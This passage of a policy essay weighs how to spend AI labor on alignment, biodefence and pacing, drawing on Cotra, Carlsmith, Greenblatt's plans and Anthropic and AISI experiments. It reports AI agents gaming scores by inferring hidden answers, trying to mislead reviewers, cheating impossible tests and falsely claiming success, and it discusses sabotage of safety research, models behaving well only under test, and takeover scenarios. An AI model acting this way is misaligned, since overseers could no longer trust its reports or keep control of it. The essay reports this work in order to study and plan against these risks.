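Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra for 80,000 Hours, suggested that alignment is "maybe the worst application" of AI labor, because a developer would be asking an AI to align itself without knowing whether it was helping or undermining the work. People who think alignment is extremely hard would distrust anything the AI proposed, so for them the plan is nearly self-contradictory. Those who think it is fairly easy could trust the AI, but they would naturally use it on the long list of other problems.

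Cotra disagreed, arguing that a misaligned AI would have reasons to do biodefence badly but would also have a reason to sabotage tools that help people think clearly, since clearer thinkers might notice its misalignment. Better defences of any kind would also make it harder for the AI to take over. Cotra accepted that misalignment is a huge obstacle to using AI labor, but thought it was an obstacle to all such labor.

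If Cotra is right, people need methods for checking and containing AI before they rely on it heavily in any field, and a planner should count the benefits of those methods in every portfolio. The planner should also choose tasks partly by how well people can check the results, whatever the subject.

But an AI equally motivated to sabotage two projects may find one much easier to sabotage. For example, a laboratory can test whether a mask leaks, whoever designed it, but a method for aligning much more capable AI might pass every test on today's models and then fail on later ones. Wiblin's doubt is therefore reasonable for alignment research that nobody can test, and much weaker for the rest.

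### Research that people can check

In a later essay, Carlsmith divides alignment research by how people can evaluate it. They can check empirical research by running experiments, and some mathematical work by examining the proofs. They can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it. Examples include identifying new ways AI could become dangerous and judging whether a large body of evidence shows that a model is safe.

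Research can require deep thinking without being conceptual in Carlsmith's sense. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith wouldn't count it as conceptual research because other physicists could test its predictions. He points out that people have a good record of judging work in physics and biology, but a much weaker one in judging philosophy and predictions about the distant future, where disagreements persist.

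Carlsmith expects that building safe superintelligence will require both kinds of research. He is cautiously optimistic that people can reach an earlier goal, AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts, mostly through research they can check. His plan has roughly three steps:

1. Automate empirical alignment research.
2. Use this labor to test ways of supervising AI on questions that people can't easily judge. For example, two AIs can argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, or researchers can look inside a model for signs of deception.
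3. Use the methods that work to decide how far to trust AI with conceptual research.

The last step is the weakest. Researchers could train a model on easy problems, check that it does well on harder ones, and hope it will also do well on problems too hard for people to judge. But the model may have learned to give answers that look right to people instead of answers that are right. Such a model would do equally well on every problem people can judge and fail only on the others. Looking inside the model might show which it learned, which is a good reason to put a lot of automated labor into interpretability.

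Omissions are also hard to check. People can usually confirm a flaw that an AI reviewer finds in a safety plan, but if the reviewer finds none, they can't easily tell whether the plan is sound or the reviewer missed something.

Mathematical research avoids some of these problems. Cotra suggested that funders should consider more mathematical safety research if AI turned out to be very good at mathematics, which it now is. But as with proofs about software, people have to correctly define the property they want to prove, and "honest" is much harder to define than "secure".

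Cotton-Barratt (2026) argues in *Three types of automated alignment work* that running alignment experiments takes nearly the same skills as improving AI, so companies will automate it without any special push. But someone still has to decide what the experiments should measure, which is much closer to conceptual research. Cotton-Barratt therefore gives higher priority to designing better measures and to helping AI do conceptual research, for instance by collecting good examples to train it on. A third kind of work is making particular models more aligned, for example by having AI inspect their training data for anything that might teach them bad habits.

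### What 97% against 23% measures

Anthropic has tested how well AI can do checkable research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude agents a small version of a problem people may face with superintelligence, which is how a weak supervisor can train a much stronger student. The teacher was a small language model. The student, a larger model, had to learn from the teacher's unreliable labels which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

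The score is the share of the performance gap that a training method recovers:

share recovered = (m − w)/(s − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's accuracy, s is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels, and m is its accuracy when it learns from the teacher with the method under test. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with correct labels. A method that recovers 23% of the gap brings the student to 64.6%, and one that recovers 97% brings it to 79.4%. (These accuracies are invented.)

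Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. IFP describes the result as a "97% performance improvement vs. 23%", which is easy to misread as meaning that the agents solved 97% of an alignment problem or made a model 97% better.

The comparison also favors the agents. They worked for about 800 hours in total, roughly seven times as long as two people working eight-hour days for a week. They started with the researchers' code and could submit unlimited answers to the scoring program, so they could keep whatever happened to score well on that test.

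Results on other tasks were more mixed. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding performance worse. The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, and found no significant improvement. Anthropic's summary describes that method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap.

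The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. Others worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the entries. The study is good evidence that AI can search very effectively for a method when it has a clear score to improve, and that people need to check how it got the score.

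### The attempt to fix ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Anthropic published a broader test, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to fix ten known faults in small language models. The first version had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the new one describes the results better.

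Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, chose a method and described it in writing before seeing any results. Another model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program tested it.

The researchers measured what share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed on each of three to five tests. They combined these shares using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. With two tests, a method that closed 90% of the gap on one and 10% on the other would score 30%, while an ordinary average would give 50%.

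| Fault | What the faulty model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Meets the letter of a goal but not its purpose | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
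| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secretive steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten faults, the top methods also beat the original models on a test the agents never saw. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This didn't happen when agents trained against only one test, so a planner should pay for several different tests of each fault.

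Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. But each person had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing it tested, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

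Chen and colleagues report that all ten fixes made the models worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of the faults. Their check for lost abilities would reliably reject only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. A company probably wouldn't accept losses of that size in a product.

The result most relevant to the chain of successors involved much larger models. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is promising, although the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the score on that same audit.

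A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. The true rate may be higher, since the count includes only the cheating the monitor detects.

### Good results on the wrong measure

Both experiments measured faults that researchers already knew how to test for. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) argue that much of alignment research lacks such tests. They worry that AI could produce a convincing but badly wrong case that its successor is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone.

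Researchers can't give a powerful AI the chance to take over to see what it does. They have to use proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, then judge how much these reveal about the real danger. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a forum post, describes this as a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. Researchers trying to make AI more capable have an easier time because they can usually run a new model and see whether it does better.

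People make mistakes in judging proxies too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to spot. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name from which the model can tell it is being tested. Models already oversell their work. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases.

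Combining evidence from several tests is also difficult. Suppose a developer runs five tests, each with a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five pass it is 1 in 100,000. If half of each test's failures come from a blind spot that all five share, the chance is about 5%, or 5,000 times as high. Copies of one AI model could easily design tests with shared blind spots, so a hundred more tests from the same agents might add little safety.

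In most sciences, experiments eventually expose such mistakes. With alignment, a developer might discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous AI. This is a strong objection to letting AI decide whether its successor is safe, but a much weaker one to using AI to find and fix known faults. A planner can partly answer it by paying for tests that rely on different assumptions.

Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies also want AI to do good work in biology and other fields where success is hard to measure, so they have commercial reasons to get better at judging such work. But he concedes that the improvements may come too late.

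### Sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues deliberately leave out AI that tries to undermine the research, for example by doing poor work on purpose, withholding its best ideas or hiding a flaw in a result. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) presents methods for testing whether leading models sabotage safety research. A good result is only partly reassuring, because a model that recognises the test might behave well only while being tested.

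Carlsmith suggests three ways to get useful research despite this danger. Developers can use AI that works on short, narrow tasks and has no long-term goals to protect. They can try to detect and remove hidden aims. If they can do neither, they can use AI that may be hostile, but only for research that people can check very strictly, and with other safeguards to stop it from doing harm. Carlsmith thinks that this last option should scare people and that developers should look for a different plan first.

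A planner who suspects the models of sabotage should put more of the alignment labor into research with checkable results and into checking those results. People should keep doing most of the conceptual work until there is better evidence about whether the models can be trusted.

### If alignment takes too long

Alignment may also be too hard to solve in a year, even with thousands of honest agents. The field is young, so there are few good examples to train AI on. Tests may also become slower. Chen and colleagues warn that some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days. In 48 hours, one chip can complete at most 96 half-hour training runs, but only one two-day run. Progress on alignment could then fall behind capabilities.

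This is a good reason to buy time. Under IFP's version of pacing, companies would move computing power away from the riskiest automated AI research once that research passed an agreed threshold. They could use the computing power for alignment, defenses in the wider world or ordinary products. Moving it from capabilities to alignment would both delay the danger and add protective labor. Cotra prefers slow, steady progress to stopping for ten years and then restarting, because a sudden restart could bring a dangerous jump.

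Alignment research can itself help people gain time. If experiments clearly show that a promising method fails as models become more capable, companies and governments will have a better reason to slow down.

When Wiblin asked in an 80,000 Hours interview why the companies' plans would fail, Cotra said the most likely reason was that they wouldn't put enough labor into alignment, rather than that alignment was too difficult. A company with AI equal to 100,000 very smart people might have only 100 of them working on safety, or 0.1%. Anthropic was well above that in July 2026, when safety work got 12% of the computing power for its automated research. But that figure covers one week at one company, and the pressure to keep up with competitors may grow.

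### If misalignment is easy, hard or distant

The two-risk model shows how these views change the portfolio. In the original example, misuse arrives at month 6 and misalignment at month 18, and the planner has one unit of labor a month. The table changes only the misalignment numbers.

| View of misalignment | Change to the example | Best use of the first six units | Misalignment risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
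| Original example | R = 0.20, k = 0.1, month 18 | 5.5 on misuse, 0.5 on alignment | 5.7% |
| Easy | R = 0.05 | All on misuse | 1.5% |
| Distant | Month 36 | All on misuse | 1.0% |
| Hard | R = 0.60, k = 0.02 | All on alignment | 41.9% |

Early labor does more good elsewhere if misalignment is easy to prevent, but a planner needs good evidence before assuming that it is. Success with ten known faults in small models doesn't show that more capable models will have no new ones. Some labor should go to looking for faults that nobody has a test for yet.

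If misalignment is hard, all 18 units should go to alignment, but the risk is still about 42%. Pacing that doubled the labor available before the danger arrived would cut it to about 29%. Alignment labor is worthwhile in this case only because each unit still reduces the risk somewhat. If k were 0.005, about five of the first six units should go to misuse instead, and gaining time would matter far more than adding agents.

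If misalignment is distant, better models can run most of the alignment experiments later. People should still start early on the parts that depend on their own judgement, such as deciding what to measure. They also have to check the AI they already use, since the agents that attacked real companies in July were not superintelligent.

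## Plans for the order of the work, and who would carry them out

Even people who agree that all of this work is worth doing must decide what to start first. Several strategists have proposed an order, and their plans differ mainly in which danger they expect to set the deadline and whose cooperation they count on.

### Defences first, or alignment first

In 2024, the AI safety researcher Logan Riggs proposed hardening defences before working on interpretability. That order suits a planner who expects attackers to cause a disaster before a misaligned AI can. It also suits AI's current skills, since people can check a software patch much more easily than an explanation of what happens inside a model.

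Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that the sequence left out security against states. This is a serious gap, because a state that steals the developer's best model can start a race that cuts the later interpretability work short, even if the developer has patched hospitals' software well. The developer should therefore start work on its own security, especially the parts that take years, at the same time as the outside defences.

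### Plans for different amounts of political will

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, starts instead from how much the people in charge are willing to give up for safety, which determines how much time there is for the work.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, in close cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and develop AI slowly |
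| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Run a focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Spend the company's lead on misalignment, then hand the work over to AI quickly |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little or no extra time | Get as much safety research as possible from limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | No extra time | Try to increase political will |

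Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, but if they are roughly right, shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would cut the total risk by about 0.7 percentage points. Greenblatt still recommends working mainly towards Plans C and D, because he also considers how likely each plan is. He concludes that the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

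The plans deal only with misalignment, so a planner has to add the other risks, which matter more the longer the plan lasts. If misuse has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each month (an invented figure), the chance is about 6% over the six months of a typical Plan C, but 70% over the ten years of Plan A. Defences that cut the monthly chance to 0.1% would reduce the ten-year figure to 11%. A government that gains ten years for alignment research therefore needs much more biodefence and cyber hardening than a company that gains six months.

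### A roadmap for a company with a short lead

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen have since worked out Plan C in more detail. Their alignment roadmap, which they call a very rough draft, accompanies the 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. It is meant for a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals, and it has four phases:

1. **Preparation.** This lasts until AI speeds up the labor in AI research about threefold. Until then, AI isn't capable enough to be a major danger by itself or to transform safety research.
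2. **Heavy use of AI labor.** The company goes on improving its AI while using it for as much protective work as possible.
3. **The pause.** Once AI is capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research, the company stops making it more capable. It spends most of its lead making sure that it can trust the AI.
4. **After the handover.** The AI develops its own successors and makes the strategic decisions. The company keeps some of its lead in reserve so that the AI doesn't have to rush.

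The first phase may already be over at Anthropic. METR estimated that the pace there had doubled, which by Redwood Research's rule of thumb would take labor working about five times faster. But METR's estimate is uncertain enough that the true labor speedup could still be below three times.

The pause comes late because better AI makes each month of it more productive. In one of his estimates, Greenblatt assumes that if AI speeds up AI research by a factor of s, it speeds up safety research by

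s^0.6

A threefold speedup in AI research then means a 1.9-fold speedup in safety research, and a fifteenfold speedup means a 5.1-fold one. A company that used a six-month lead to pause would get about 12 months' worth of ordinary safety research if it paused at the threefold speedup, and about 30 months' worth if it paused at the fifteenfold speedup.

The calculation leaves out the danger of reaching the second point. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some of that danger to get the extra research, but they would stop earlier if the company could no longer control its AI, or if its lead were long enough for more than one pause. A planner who thinks even moderately capable AI is likely to be hostile should stop earlier still.

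During the second phase, the AI labor goes first to safety research and then to gaining time, for example by building verification technology for treaties or showing governments what AI can do. The company should also improve its AI's judgement on questions that people can't easily check, and prepare for the handover. Defences for the outside world, such as biodefence, get only enough labor for the easiest projects. Greenblatt and Larsen think these defences would matter more under Plans A and B, which fits the arithmetic above.

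The roadmap treats misalignment as the main danger, with the deadline set by rivals catching up. That order is reasonable for an AI company, which knows its own models better than anyone else. A foundation shouldn't copy it, because if every developer follows the roadmap, biodefence will be short of labor everywhere.

The projects Greenblatt and Larsen list under "buying time" include military research that would help the leading country stay ahead, though they warn that this research is dangerous and that a misaligned AI could seize the resulting weapons. Verification technology can buy time without that danger, so it should come first.

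### When poor security changes the order

The roadmap changes if the leading company can't protect its models. Suppose Chinese developers keep up with an American company mainly by copying its work. If the company halves its speed, the Chinese developers have less to copy and slow down too. The company gets more time at each level of capability without losing its position, so slowing down early has almost no downside. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that American companies might go as fast as China could go without their help.

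This advice works only if the American companies slow down together and Chinese developers would make slow progress alone. It partly reverses if the companies improve their security, because rivals can then no longer copy the leader, and any slowdown uses up a real lead. In that case, the leader should save its lead for the stage when AI speeds up safety research most.

Greenblatt and Larsen write that the most likely result of Plan C is arguably still a takeover by misaligned AI, because a few months is so little time. They also discuss a company that stops improving its AI, lets its rivals overtake it, and puts all its resources into safety research that it gives away. This would show governments that the company was serious, but its leaders would probably refuse to do it, and its rivals might not use the research.

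### Ten years instead of ten months

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its six authors include Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. They worry about losing control of AI, and also about the concentration of power and governments having too little time to make policy.

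80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises the deal's first principle as prohibiting rapid progress driven by automated AI research. The plan doesn't depend on knowing which risk comes first, because very fast AI research brings all of them closer, and ten years is long enough to build factories, train inspectors and negotiate treaties.

The scenario limits progress mainly by slowing the search for better algorithms, while countries keep building data centers. One contributor would rather restrict the supply of computing power, which he thinks could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. But a planner who relies on AI labor would get only as much of it from fifteen years with a tenth of the computing power as from a year and a half with all of it, though people building mask factories or negotiating treaties would still have the full fifteen years.

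Readers of the announcement also argued about whether researchers should have to publish their work, as the plan requires. One reader feared that someone would publish an algorithm that could run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, which limits on data centers could not prevent. One of the authors replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out. The first reader's argument is stronger if such an algorithm is likely to exist, but openness looks safer if progress keeps depending mostly on computing power.

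### Measures that don't depend on the order

Todd looks for measures that help, or at least do no harm, according to many different views of AI, instead of guessing what comes first. He then picks those that are most neglected relative to the good they could do, particularly in the most dangerous scenarios. His list of 11 priorities includes alignment research, independent testing, better security at AI companies and protection against pandemics. He estimates that a few thousand people work full-time on such measures, while more than 100,000 work on bringing advanced AI sooner.

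Todd wants alignment research to speed up before AI research does. He also thinks that an extra year could be especially valuable if it came just as AI began to speed up its own development, and that it would be much easier to agree on than an indefinite pause.

Requiring broad agreement can rule out the measure that would reduce risk more on average. Suppose three views of AI are equally likely to be right. One measure would cut the risk by 1 percentage point whichever is right. Another would cut it by 6 points if the first view is right and raise it by 1 point otherwise. The second measure cuts the risk by about 1.3 points on average, but a planner who insists on doing no harm under any view would reject it. But people who think a measure is harmful will often fight it, and their opposition could easily wipe out such a small advantage.

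The list also leaves out how much labor each item should get. It is a good source of projects for a planner who has no idea which risk will bind first, but a planner with real evidence about the order should use that evidence.

### Pacing

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that society may need time to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days after publication. The signers included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

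The letter is a request for the option to slow down, so it doesn't specify when to use that option or what the freed labor should do. IFP criticises the letter for offering little justification for its claims and making a request that could cover almost any policy. In IFP's more specific version, the government would encourage companies to move staff as well as computing power to safety, resilience or wider use of existing AI once their research passed a set threshold.

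Suppose, for illustration, that a company uses 60% of its computing power for automated AI research and 6% for safety. When its research passes the threshold, it moves half of the 60% elsewhere. If a third of what it moves goes to safety, the safety share rises from 6% to 16%, while AI research continues at a slower pace. IFP points out that even paced research might go much faster than today's.

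A conditional rule may also be easier to agree on. Someone who doubts that automation will greatly speed up progress can accept a strict threshold because they don't expect any company to reach it. IFP also wants to avoid rules that put cautious companies at a disadvantage or create a regulator that a government could easily misuse.

The proposal has two weaknesses as a source of protective labor. First, a company could comply by moving everything into products, which would earn money and slow dangerous research but wouldn't protect anyone from a virus. A planner who wants more than a delay has to push for a minimum share for protection. Second, the proposal takes effect late. If the threshold comes six months before the danger, slow projects such as stockpiles have to begin before anyone reaches it.

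### Why companies wait for each other

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. For example, two equal companies might each try to maximize their market share multiplied by the chance that no catastrophe occurs. The chance of catastrophe is 5% if both pace their research, 10% if only one does, and 15% if both race. A company that races alone gets 80% of the market. The table gives one company's results.

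| | Its rival paces | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It paces | 0.475 | 0.18 |
| It races | 0.72 | 0.425 |

Racing is better for each company whatever its rival does, so both race and get 0.425 each, although each would get 0.475 if both paced. If racing alone brings less than about 53% of the market, a company has nothing to gain by breaking an agreement to pace. Quick detection is therefore very valuable, because a company caught within a week can't build much of a lead. AI labor spent improving verification could do more for pacing than the same labor spent arguing for it.

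The companies say they want such coordination. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI supports an international organisation that could slow development when necessary, so that resilience, safety and alignment can keep up. The document also lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. After July's break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to pace development to allow "enough time for society to harden", according to Axios.

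### What the companies have promised

Any of these plans could fail because nobody reassigns the labor. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect to use AI for much of their future safety work, but that none has said what fraction of its AI labor will go to it. A company could therefore put only 100 of its 100,000 AI workers on safety, as in Cotra's hypothetical example, without breaking a promise. Those 100 might do more safety research than the company had ever done, but still far too little given how fast its other work was moving.

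The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their AI came close to certain danger levels. The slowdown the companies now call for would take effect only if several developers, including some in the United States and China, stopped together on terms everyone could verify. None has promised to go first, and they haven't said what would start or end a pause or who would decide.

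Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. But the changes to the pledges are documented. In the companies' defence, a conditional promise makes sense in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company that slows down alone does worst. However, the promise commits them to very little while nobody can check whether its condition has been met. The best evidence that a company will sometimes act alone is OpenAI's decision to pause its training after its models broke out in July, though it was responding to harm that had already happened.

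OpenAI made the clearest promise of labor in July 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team to work on controlling AI smarter than people. It pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said that it never got close to that amount. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 people, less than a year after announcing it.

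Part of the problem was the wording. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. A fixed amount equal to 20% of OpenAI's computing power in July 2023 would also have shrunk to 1.25% of the total after four years if the company's supply had doubled every year. A useful promise would specify a share of current computing power and what counts towards it, and let an outsider check it every few months.

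Two newer developments are more encouraging, but neither is a promise of this kind. Anthropic has published the share of computing power that went to safety work in one week of July 2026, which shows that a company can measure it. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected to OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to AI resilience. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI writes that the foundation will invest at least the first $1 billion in the 12 months from March 2026, with resilience as a core focus. That is a lot of money for independent testing and safety research, but OpenAI doesn't say in its answers how much will go to resilience, and it doesn't commit any of its own AI labor there.

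Cotra doubts that a large company can suddenly move most of its labor in an emergency, and would prefer to increase safety's share gradually. A company that now gives safety 12% of its automated research could reach 50% in a year by adding about three percentage points a month. If it fell behind in the second month, outsiders would find out while there was still time to object. Cotra would like companies to report separately the shares of human labor, AI labor and training effort that go to safety, since a company could easily raise one while cutting another.

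### Writing a share into law

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that companies could agree to use half their computing power for safety, so that none would fall behind the others. Cotra replied that such a contract would probably break antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. A government could make an exception or organise the agreement itself.

A government could also require the 50%, but it would have to define safety research. Suppose 10% of a company's computing power goes to work that only improves safety, 60% to work that only improves capability, and 30% to work that does both, such as teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably. The safety share is 10% if the mixed work counts as capability and 40% if it counts as safety. If it counts as safety, the company could meet the target by moving another 10% of its computing power into mixed work it wanted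 to do anyway.

Cotra imagines auditors going from team to team asking people what they are working on, and thinks this would require regulators who understand the technology much better than governments do now. Even then, an auditor might have trouble telling a serious safety project from a useless one.

IFP's approach partly avoids this problem, because officials have to define only the most dangerous research, not everything that makes AI safer. It is probably easier to agree that thousands of agents designing the next model are doing risky research than to agree on what half of a company's projects are for. Companies would still have an incentive to describe their work as falling below the threshold, so the government would need its own access to the records.

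### What a foundation needs

A foundation can choose protective work without worrying about falling behind a rival, but it doesn't own the models. Todd recommends securing computing power, access to models and money in advance, so that people can use them at very short notice when AI research speeds up.

Whether the best models will be for sale depends largely on competition. Cotra expects the leading companies to be within about a month of each other at the start of crunch time, with investors pressing each to earn money. Anyone who can pay will therefore probably be able to buy AI labor. Later, the leader may pull further ahead as its AI improves itself faster and faster. It might then keep its best models secret or use them to gain power.

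The foundation's own procedures could also waste much of the window. Cotra explained that at Open Philanthropy, a fairly junior employee usually proposed a grant, which then went through two to four layers of approval. That works for ordinary grants, but nobody would let a junior employee decide to spend a billion dollars on AI labor. If the foundation takes two months to agree on a new procedure, it loses a sixth of a one-year window.

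The foundation's leaders may also have good reason to hesitate. Wiblin pointed out that they could spend $10 billion on what looked like the start of an intelligence explosion, find that it was a false alarm, and have nothing left. The foundation can limit this risk by planning beforehand to spend in stages. For instance, it might spend 5% of the money when trials show that AI can do a type of research as well as its current grantees, and more only if the results hold up when people check them.

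Such trials should cover each field the foundation supports. Cotra worries that AI might become excellent at mathematics or technical safety research while remaining poor at making grants. The foundation's own staff would then see little change in their daily work and could miss the moment to spend. Cotra suggests separately tracking how much grant money goes to AI labor and regularly checking whether that share is growing as fast as AI's usefulness.

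Models that anyone can download are a useful backup, because no company or government can easily take them away once the foundation has them on its own chips. If the recent gap in cyber skills holds, they would be about half a year behind the best models. A foundation that relied on them alone might wait until the middle of the window for abilities that paying customers had at the start. It should also negotiate long-term access to the best models now, while several companies are still competing to sell it.
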